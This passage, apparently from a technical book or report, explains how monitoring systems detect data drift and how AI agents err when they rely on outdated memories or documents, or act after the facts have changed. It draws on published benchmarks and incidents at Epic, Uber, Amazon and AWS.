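Chance alone might produce a gap that big. To check, a program can draw many random batches of the same size from the old shares. The p-value is the fraction of those batches with a gap of at least 0.10, and a common rule is to raise an alarm if it is below 5%. The p-value is about 7% with 100 invoices, so there is no alarm, but almost zero with 1,000, which triggers one.

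In very large batches, the test responds to changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the p-value is 0.15%, low enough to raise an alarm. The KS test also needs values with a natural order, such as invoice sizes, so it can't be used for application methods (branch, online, telephone).

Banks more often use the population stability index, or PSI:

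PSI = Σ(a − e) ln(a/e)

The letters e and a stand for the expected and actual shares in each category, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all categories.

| Invoice size | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one, and anything higher means a substantial one. The hospital would get no alarm, although the share of large invoices has risen by half. The products are never negative, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. If a category disappears, the PSI is infinite.

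The rule of thumb ignores batch size. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of categories and n the number of new records. With ten categories and 50 records, that is already 0.18. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) criticises fixed PSI limits because they lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and too rarely when samples are large.

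### What sets the delay

An office that handles 20 invoices a day needs ten days to collect a batch of 200. It could test smaller batches sooner, but chance would affect the results more. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset about people's incomes, in which nothing had changed. With ten categories and an alarm level of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records. The average number of days with false alarms fell to about 12 with 150 records and 1.6 with 200, and was close to zero with larger batches.

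Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days, using batches of 200. The KS test took an average of 7.4 days to detect a rise of five years and 2 days to detect a rise of 20 years. The PSI took 5.2 and 2.6 days. Another well-known test, maximum mean discrepancy, never detected the change with its default settings.

The KS test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30, which is suspiciously low. At a 5% threshold, even one feature should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and this dataset had 14 features. The software probably applied a stricter threshold by default, since the results with and without a correction for multiple tests are identical.

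When a company tests many features for drift, false alarms add up, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features and a 5% threshold, each feature would need a p-value below 0.25%. That prevents most false alarms, but a real change then has to be larger or last longer before it triggers an alarm.

Repeating a test every day causes a similar problem. *What Changed?* (2026) tried a method whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often somebody checks the results. The method raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect drift.

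The longest delay in detecting real drift is often the wait for true outcomes. If a bank predicts that 5% of its new borrowers will default within 12 months, it has to wait 12 months to check the prediction fully. Banks use the PSI partly to avoid this wait, but it shows only whether the applicants have changed.

### Which changes the tests detect

In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early comparison of drift tests, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two collections of small images in various ways and counted how often each test detected the change. The best method overall passed the images through a model already trained to classify them, then ran KS tests on the model's output scores. The table shows how often it detected some of the changes.

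| Change to the images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight rotation, shift and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Heavy noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |

Each figure is an average over cases in which the change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. When it affected only 10%, the method detected 25% of changes with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. The 10% case is more relevant to outdated records, which are often a small minority of a file.

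Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the new images showed objects from different angles, and the model classified them as accurately as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out more generally that tests on single features are independent of the model's performance, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. Newer methods try to flag only harmful changes. One such method, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), worked on medical and image data, but its detection rates varied between runs and it needed careful tuning.

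Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, inserting drift at known moments. A detector that used only the inputs ranked first when they suddenly shuffled the input fields, and close to last when they changed the right answers and left the inputs alone. Nearly all detectors did worse when the change was gradual. The two best overall, SEED and STEPD, tracked the model's errors. But the benchmark supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction, which a bank or a hospital can rarely do.

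### Models that lose accuracy with age

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) investigated what happens without retraining. They used four standard types of model and 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on a year of data and tested it on data from a later date.

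Models became less accurate as they aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although the data was chosen to exclude abrupt changes. The decline was sometimes sudden. One neural network worked well for about a year and then got much worse, while a simple linear model remained accurate on the same data.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift, and that changes in the data alone can't tell engineers when to retrain. The second conclusion is more convincing, because a monitor that tracked only the data would have given the same reading for the neural network and the linear model, even though only one of them failed. Real drift may explain more of the decline than they suggest, since data without abrupt changes can still contain slow changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

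### Detection times at Uber

Companies seldom publish how long they take to detect bad data. Uber's *D3* (2023) is an exception. It describes a monitoring system the company built after one component of its fares went missing from 10% of sessions in major American cities. An experiment had changed how the app recorded fares, and a data scientist noticed the missing data 45 days later. Uber's incidents of partly missing data took on average five times as long to detect as failures of a whole pipeline.

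The new system calculates daily statistics for each column, such as the average and the share of empty values. It uses the past 90 days to predict a normal range for each statistic and raises an alarm when one falls outside its range. It also checks cities and app versions separately, because a fault in one city may barely change the national figure.

Uber reports that the average detection time fell to two days, more than 20 times faster than before. The comparison seems to be with the single 45-day incident, and the system had found only a handful of serious faults by then, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. The improvement is still large. Most of the faults were missing or corrupted values, however, and a stale record would not have stood out in the same way.

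### The sepsis alert

Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, to warn staff which patients may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses reported that there were too many.

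*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did, a 43% increase in alerts even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

It is less clear which kind of drift this was. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be real drift. One of them chaired the committee that withdrew the model. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share of alerts. They did not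 test whether the alerts had become less accurate. Even if the alerts were right, the nurses had more of them to handle.

A PSI monitor would probably not have been faster than the nurses. The PSI for the share of patients with alerts across all 24 hospitals was about 0.03 in the third week after the first case and just over 0.10 in the fourth, when Michigan switched the model off. A KS test on so many patients would have detected the change by the second week, when the share reached 11%, but it would probably also have raised alarms before the pandemic, because the share already varied from week to week.

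Whether a monitor detects drift also depends on the period it examines. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a window covering only the latest 14 days revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

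### Single records and frozen feeds

Drift tests compare whole collections of records, and Rabanser and colleagues say their method can't judge an individual record. If one invoice in 10,000 moves from the small category to the large one, the PSI rises by about 0.00000007. Marlow Laundry's outdated account number would not have changed the PSI at all, because the entry in the hospital's file never changed. The entry for the Minab school also stayed the same for about ten years while the building changed.

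When a whole feed stops updating, a drift monitor can be misleading. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, warns that a model may keep working fairly well after one of its tables stops updating, then slowly get worse. The Google Play app store once used a table six months out of date. Refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%, which suggests the old data had been reducing installs without anyone noticing. Systems that fall back on an old file when they reject a new one, as Cloudflare's now does, can also end up running on data that has stopped updating.

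A frozen feed has a PSI of exactly zero from one day to the next. Real data is never that stable, so a monitor should also raise an alarm when values change too little. It can count the new or altered values each day, or check the date of the newest entry.

The hospital could estimate how long a pause between account changes is normal. If it has 5,000 suppliers and 2% change their bank accounts each year, it should record about 100 changes a year, or two a week. A week without any would happen by chance about 15% of the time, but three weeks without any only about 0.3% of the time, so an alarm after three weeks would be reasonable. The test has to count only changes to account numbers, because postcode corrections would make the file look active. It would detect that staff had stopped updating accounts, but not that they had missed Marlow's.

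### Daily monitoring of fast decisions

A system that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions between one daily check and the next. If a fault took two days to detect, which is Uber's average, the system would make 172,800 decisions before anyone knew. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, so a daily report would have come too late to prevent the loss.

However, a fast system supplies enough data for the monitor to run more often. At one decision a second, a batch of 200 fills in just over three minutes. The office with 20 invoices a day needs ten days, but each system has made 200 decisions when its batch is full. If the inputs change and the monitor tests every 200 records, a faster system need not take more wrong actions before the alarm.

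Testing every 200 seconds means 432 tests a day, and at a 5% threshold about 22 of them would raise false alarms. A stricter threshold would require larger batches. Someone also has to respond to the alarms, and at Cloudflare diagnosing the problem took far longer than detecting it. A system this fast would probably have to pause automatically, even though some of the stops would be unnecessary.

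Testing more often does not help when the monitor needs true outcomes. A lender that approves 20 loans a day will have approved 7,300 by the time the first ones are a year old, and one that approves 2,000 a day will have approved 730,000. Lenders usually count three missed payments as a default, so with monthly payments the first defaults could appear after about three months. By then the faster lender would have approved about 180,000 loans.

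## AI agents that rely on outdated memories and documents

A drift monitor can't detect that Marlow Laundry's account number is out of date, but a payment agent that could search all the hospital's documents might find the new owner's letter in the contracts system. It might also find the old entry in the supplier file, and models often choose badly between the two.

### How an agent finds a fact

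A language model, which reads and writes text, can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, the text it receives with each request. An organisation's files are usually too long to fit, so the agent looks up the parts it needs. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it normally has four steps:

1. A program splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
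2. When the agent needs a fact, the program turns the question into numbers in the same way.
3. The program ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's.
4. It copies the top few passages into the model's context, and the model answers from them.

An agent's memory works in much the same way, except that the agent writes many of the passages itself, for instance by noting what a user told it last month. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on this kind of lasting memory, found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. It also notes that an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired.

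A passage's similarity to a question shows whether it is about the right subject, but not whether it is still true. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who left the team Bora-Hansgrohe for TotalEnergies. An agent's memory might contain one sentence saying he rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and another saying he rides for TotalEnergies. If someone asks which team Sagan rides for now, both sentences match the question about equally well because it names Sagan but neither team, so small, incidental differences in wording determine which one ranks first.

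Murshed collected 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and politicians' posts, and kept 468 of them for the final test. Plain similarity search put an outdated version first on 53.0% of the questions, and a keyword search did so on 59.2%. Most of these facts had only two versions, so an agent choosing at random would have done about as well.

A simple remedy is to take the two most similar results and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the share was only 53.3% for the facts that change most, the 45 with three or more versions, because the newest version was often not among the two results compared.

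### Old and new versions side by side

The model reads all the passages it receives. Murshed gave the top five results to two language models and counted their correct answers, first without the year of each statement and then with it.

| How the memory handles old versions | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them, ranks by similarity | 56% | 61% | 96% | 96% |
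| Keeps them, puts the newer of the top two first | 33% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Overwrites them | 98% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Without dates, sorting made Qwen less accurate, even though it doubled the share of correct first results. The old versions further down the list were still misleading the model. Murshed confirmed this by comparing two memories that, for each question, returned the same first result and differed only in whether old versions could appear below it. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the memory that overwrote old versions and 32.7% with the one that kept them.

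*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models and ruled out the amount of text as the cause of their errors. Given the latest statement of a fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, even though the statements were numbered and the instructions said that higher numbers replaced lower ones.

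Many of the "latest" facts in that test were false in the real world. One was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the "obsolete" statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. The models may therefore have relied on what they had learned in training, which they could not do for a private detail such as a laundry's account number.

Real changes to facts also lead models to wrong answers when an outdated passage appears alongside the current one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built 96,124 questions from edits to Wikipedia and tested three models on 10,000 of them. Each passage carried the date it was last modified, and the instructions told the models to prefer the newest information. Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and otherwise replied that it did not know. When an outdated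 passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, it got 81% right and 14% wrong. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77% right to 54%, and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 20%.

The order of the passages also mattered, but the best order varied by model. When the context held only the current and the outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B did better with the newer one first (90% against 75%), while Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newer one last (70% against 42%). Murshed's Qwen model also did better when the newest statement came last. An engineer who tunes the order for one model could therefore make another perform worse.

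Dates seem to have helped much more in Murshed's test than in Ouyang's. The two tests used different models and different kinds of dates. Murshed's statements included the year a fact became true, whereas a Wikipedia date shows only when somebody last edited the article. Apart from GLM-4.6, the models in these three studies are small or date from 2024, and newer ones may be misled less often by outdated text.

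If the hospital's agent saw the letter and the old entry together, each with a reliable date, it would probably choose the letter. But a later correction to Marlow's postcode could give the old account number a newer date than the letter, and an agent that relied on dates would then choose the wrong account. When Murshed shuffled the dates, sorting by date put the current version first only 48.4% of the time, barely better than ignoring dates.

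### A single outdated document

An agent often finds only the old document, because nobody has written a new one or the search misses it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with 317 pieces of official advice or law that authorities had since reversed: 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from online platform policies. In one of the medical cases, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers to heart-attack patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

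The researchers first asked a model each question without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one outdated document added, and counted how many correct answers the model abandoned. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37% without being told to trust the document. When the instructions said to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

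The higher figures partly measure how closely the models followed instructions. The lower figures are better evidence of misplaced trust, but they come from only about 50 questions per model. Each "document" was also a single line, without the context that might make a reader suspicious. The stricter instruction is still fairly realistic, since companies do tell their agents to rely on company documents.

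With that instruction, the rates for four models and four subjects ranged from 17% to 91%. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate, on software, and the highest, on medicine, so a larger model was not consistently safer. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026. After seeing one outdated document, it changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had previously got right. Unlike an agent with a search tool, the model could not look for a second source.

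Current documents had just as strong an effect. When given one, the models adopted the right answer in 97% to 100% of the medical cases they had previously got wrong. Retrieval is useful because models readily accept documents, so an engineer who simply trained this tendency away would also lose the benefit of new information.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether a date was enough to stop a model from following old advice. They showed the same old document with the question dated either before or after the advice changed. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. With a prompt that stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved much less.

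This is consistent with Murshed's finding that dates help, because a model given two versions of a fact can compare their dates. When it has only one version, the date doesn't show whether the fact has changed since. The agent paying Marlow needed the date when the old number stopped being correct, which nobody had entered.

Filtering documents before the model reads them helped only a little. Ahmed and colleagues reordered search results by relevance and date when each set held one current and two outdated documents. The share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues tried a search engine that ranked older pages lower. The share of questions with outdated documents in the top five results fell from 88% to about 50%, but the share with current documents also fell, from 87% to 70%. If a fact has not changed, an old page may be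 the only correct one.

### Changes that nobody states

Marlow's new owner might write to announce the sale without mentioning a bank account. A clerk would probably realise that the payment details could have changed, but the letter would not directly contradict the old entry.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which later evidence shows only indirectly that a memory is no longer valid. In one, a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day. Months later he mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. The researchers hid such remarks in long conversation histories and tested the assistant with three kinds of question. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycled to work. The second was a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle he rides every day, which assumed the old fact was still true. The third was a practical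 request for a commuting plan.

| Kind of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | 80.5% | 22% | 90% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 22% | 2% | 76.5% |
| Practical request | 63% | 23% | 37.5% |
| All questions | 55.2% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2%. It usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it, but mostly followed requests that assumed the fact was still true. This is a concern for payment agents, because an instruction to pay Marlow's invoice to the account on file also assumes that the account details are current. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, so today's models may do better.

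In half of the scenarios, the new evidence concerned the same fact as the old memory, as when someone who lived in Seattle signs a lease in Portland. In the other half, the model had to work out that a change in one thing affected another, as with the broken leg. Gemini scored 64% on the first half and 46% on the second. The sale of the laundry resembles the harder second half, since the model would have to connect a change of owner with a change of bank account.

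Some of the harder scenarios are debatable. In one, a person who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the test treats this as a sign that the person has moved. A sensible assistant might think the person was on holiday, or ask. But such ambiguity doesn't account for the poor results on the easier half.

Chao and colleagues also examined five existing memory systems, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. LightMem scored highest, at 17.8%. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions and false-assumption requests, but even with that evidence it failed 99% of the false-assumption requests. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It found the corresponding old memory about 60% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

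When new information arrives, CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues designed in response, looks for older memories that the information might affect, including memories on other subjects. It marks each one as current, outdated, replaced or unknown, then answers questions only from memories still classed as valid. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% with CUPMEM and 8.7% without it. The "unknown" mark would be especially useful to the hospital, because the agent could hold Marlow's payments after the sale until somebody confirmed the account.

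On practical requests, however, CUPMEM did worse than Gemini without any memory system. *TRACE* (2026) describes a later system that scored only 39% on a combined measure for the harder half of the scenarios, compared with 18% for the best rival memory system.

### Overwriting, marking and deleting

Overwriting old versions gave the best results in Murshed's test when the models saw no dates. *TEPA* (2026) reports a similar gain on simple numbered facts. A memory that kept only the latest value answered 89.0% of questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for one that kept everything. A more elaborate system for revoking old memories also scored 89.0%, so simple facts may not need the extra complexity.

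A program can overwrite an old statement only if it can match the new one to the same fact. A program that matched names exactly put the current version first 97.2% of the time when every statement contained a person's full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. More flexible name-matching recovered most of the loss. The hospital would have the same difficulty if Marlow's new owner traded under a slightly different name.

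Overwriting also works only if information arrives in the right order. When Murshed shuffled the order, the same name-matching program's score fell from 97.2% to 47.2%. If a hospital scanned its old files into the agent's memory, an account number from 2019 could replace the current one. Overwriting also destroys the history an auditor would need.

Marking a fact as superseded keeps the history, but the search has to take the mark into account. Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marked the old version in 157 of 179 updates that Murshed gave it. Its default search ignored these marks, just as the analyst's note about the Minab school went unused. The current version therefore came first only 34.7% of the time, which rose to 83.3% when Murshed made the search put valid facts first.

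Facts in an AI agent's memory can be wrongly marked as outdated. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) removed facts marked as outdated before three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a larger Claude Sonnet model) answered questions about a user. One user, for example, had said he lived in Boston and later that he had moved to Austin. When every mark was correct, removing the marked facts raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points. When about half the marks were wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points because the program was deleting current facts.

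Keeping every fact and only adding labels was also unsafe. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, good labels raised accuracy by about 16 points, but bad ones lowered it by about 12 because the model relied on them. Vinayaka recommends showing the model everything without labels when the labels are unreliable.

Vinayaka also found that deleting a current fact by mistake did more damage than keeping an outdated one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 20% error rate, removing facts raised accuracy by 18 points when the errors left old facts in place, but by only about 5 when they deleted current ones. That comparison counts all wrong answers as equally bad. A missing account number delays a payment, while an outdated one sends the money to the wrong person, so the hospital might reasonably prefer to delete too much.

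Another remedy is to let ordinary code choose between versions of a fact. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) proposes a system in which the model only picks out the statements relevant to the question, and a short program then selects the one with the highest serial number. With GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 78.0% of questions about single facts correctly, compared with 54% for the best previously published system.

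In a closer comparison, with the same model and search results, the gain was 10.8 points, but the prompt and other settings had changed along with the rule. In a narrower test that changed only the final choice, the average gain was two points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from making the model find the relevant statements before it answers, rather than from the rule itself. On 45 questions about long conversations, the rule did no better than the model's own judgment.

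A fixed rule may still suit payments, because an auditor can check it and it gives the same result every time. But it works only if every statement has a trustworthy date or number, and it can't select a letter that never mentions an account number.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon has confirmed a failure of this kind. In March 2026, its shopping website and app had several outages within a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out, access their accounts or see product prices for six hours.

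Amazon said in a public statement that in one of the incidents, which it did not identify, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the incidents and said that the cause of this one was "unrelated to AI". According to the company, an engineer made an error and its systems let the effects spread further than they should have.

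The company has a point, since an engineer who read the wiki directly could have made the same mistake. But someone who opens a neglected page may notice its age or a reference to a program that no longer exists, and a tool's confident summary can leave those clues out. In this case, an engineer had the chance to catch the error before the advice was acted on, but did not.

Amazon's internal documents seem to have been less definite about AI's role. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw a draft that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without those words. CNBC reported that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, which would deliberately restore some slack. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

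Amazon also said it had updated its internal guidance. That should keep this mistake from happening again, but other old pages could cause similar ones. A page that only one engineer a month used to open can now influence the tool's answer to anyone who asks a related question.

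## When the world changes between an agent's check and its action

An agent can read an up-to-date record and still act on false information, because the facts can change while it decides what to do. Suppose the hospital's payment agent reads at noon that an invoice from Marlow Laundry is unpaid. While the agent is processing the invoice, a clerk pays it by hand, and twelve seconds after noon the agent pays it again.

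The check-to-action gap is the time between reading a fact and acting on it. If the fact changes during that time, the action may be wrong. Security researchers call this fault "time-of-check to time-of-use" and have studied it since at least the 1990s. In the classic case, a program checks that a user has permission to open a file, then opens the file by name a moment later. An attacker who swaps the file between those two steps can make the program open one the user isn't allowed to access.

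The gap matters more when the fact changes quickly. Under the constant-rate formula used earlier, a supplier's bank account that changes at a rate of 2% a year has about six chances in a billion of changing during a ten-second gap. The chance is about 0.3% for a stock count that changes once an hour on average, and about 15% for a price that changes once a minute on average.

### Why deliberation widens the gap

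An ordinary program can check a fact and act on it within milliseconds. An agent has to run a language model in between, and often takes more than ten seconds to choose a single action (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026, *Gym-Anything-RT*). Aggarwal and Welleck built 100 small video games that keep moving while the agent thinks. In one, the agent has to enter a code by clicking the keys of a rotating keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, passed 9% of the games in real time and 75% when the games paused until it acted.

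Moving from the low reasoning setting to the high one raised Astra's score from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that did not require quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% in real time. Letting the model write code raised its overall real-time score to 31%. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

This counts against the claim that speed is to blame, because here slowness causes the errors. A deliberate delay can cause them too. If the hospital restored its fifteen-hour overnight hold, a clerk would have more time to discover that Marlow had changed hands, but there would also be more time for somebody to pay the same invoice twice. A hold is therefore safest if the hospital repeats its checks when the hold ends.

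### Tool calls and web pages

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for this problem in 66 everyday tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and then act on the assumption that it had not changed. The paper tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewording the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The third defence combined the reading and acting steps into one tool, so the model no longer had to reason between them.

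Together, the defences cut the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%, and the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The reduction in the gap is much more impressive, since with 66 tasks, 12% and 8% are only about eight runs and five. It is also unclear how 55 vulnerable plans led to only eight vulnerable runs. The 12% may count only runs that the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight.

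Web pages are a harder case because the agent doesn't control them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout after the agent had chosen where to click, for instance by placing a subscription button over the link to an article. Others changed a value. An agent told to buy a ticket for no more than $600 saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 before it clicked. On the remaining pages, something expired, such as a one-time password.

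All ten agents failed when values changed or passwords expired. Three of them coped with the layout changes because they selected a named element of the page, while the others clicked on a position on the screen. Selecting an element by name does not help if a price on the page has gone up.

The researchers then tried two remedies on one of the agents. Adding a warning about page changes to its instructions made no measurable difference. The other was a small program that recorded changes to the page while the model was planning and cancelled the action if it found any. The agent had failed in all 14 cases without the program but failed in none with it, across ten runs of each case. The program added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click, compared with about ten seconds of planning.

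However, the program cancels an action whether or not the change matters. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger a cancellation, but they did not measure how often this happens. The program also monitors only the page, so it would miss a price that had changed on the shop's server but not on the screen.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, found that warnings help somewhat when an agent has to answer a question instead of clicking. They changed files just after an agent had read them, then asked questions that depended on the new contents. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 correctly with no help and 26 when alerted that the file had changed. It answered all 40 correctly when a program replaced the old text in its context with the new text or made it read the file again. Two other models showed the same pattern.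 The correct answers were real facts, so the models may have known some of them from training. They would probably do worse without help on a hospital's private files.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

The most expensive recent example of the fault did not involve AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region became unable to connect to DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains why.

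To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a kind of directory, and gets back a numerical address. The addresses change often as AWS adds machines or takes broken ones out of use. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that the directory stays up to date if one of them fails. The outage happened in the following steps:

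1. An Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began updating a list of directory entries one by one.
2. The Enactor met unusually long delays. In the meantime, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor applied one of the newer plans to the whole list, then started a clean-up process to delete plans that were much older.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which AWS says "was stale by this time".
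5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. The main entry no longer contained any addresses.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the directory as the source after 50 minutes and restored it at 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40, but other AWS services took until the afternoon to recover.

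AWS engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk (automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*) that the Enactors took turns using a lock. The delayed Enactor had failed to get the lock several times in a row, which made it wait longer. The designers had expected that an Enactor might sometimes apply a slightly old plan, but not one this old. Howard also said that one alarm had pointed directly to the cause but was lost among hundreds of others, like the emails at Knight Capital. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and had a corrected version running in every region by 28 October.

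The same fault can occur in AI agents because it requires only a check at the start of a job, a delay, and an action that relies on the check. A payment agent that confirms at nine o'clock that it has the latest list of approved invoices, then works through 400 of them, has the same weakness as the delayed Enactor. If a manager withdraws an invoice at ten, the agent may still pay it at eleven. The Enactors normally finished quickly, which is probably why the fault stayed hidden for so long. A language model is slow every time, so long delays between check and action are much more common.

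Repeating the freshness check immediately before each update would have greatly reduced the risk, as would requiring the clean-up process to test whether a plan was in use at the moment of deletion.

### Three commit guards

A commit guard is a test that runs as an action takes effect and blocks it if a stated condition no longer holds. Ideally the database performs the test and the action as one indivisible operation, so nothing can change in between. The hard part is deciding what to test. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of guard on 16 common computing operations, such as restarting a job or giving somebody access to a system.

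In one of their examples, an agent is preparing to promote a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17. The database adds one to the version number whenever the record changes. An any-change guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A version guard blocks it if this record is no longer at version 17. A condition guard ignores version numbers and rechecks whether the promotion is safe.

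| What changed before the promotion | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot failed validation, now version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updated an audit field, now version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program wrote a note elsewhere, still version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

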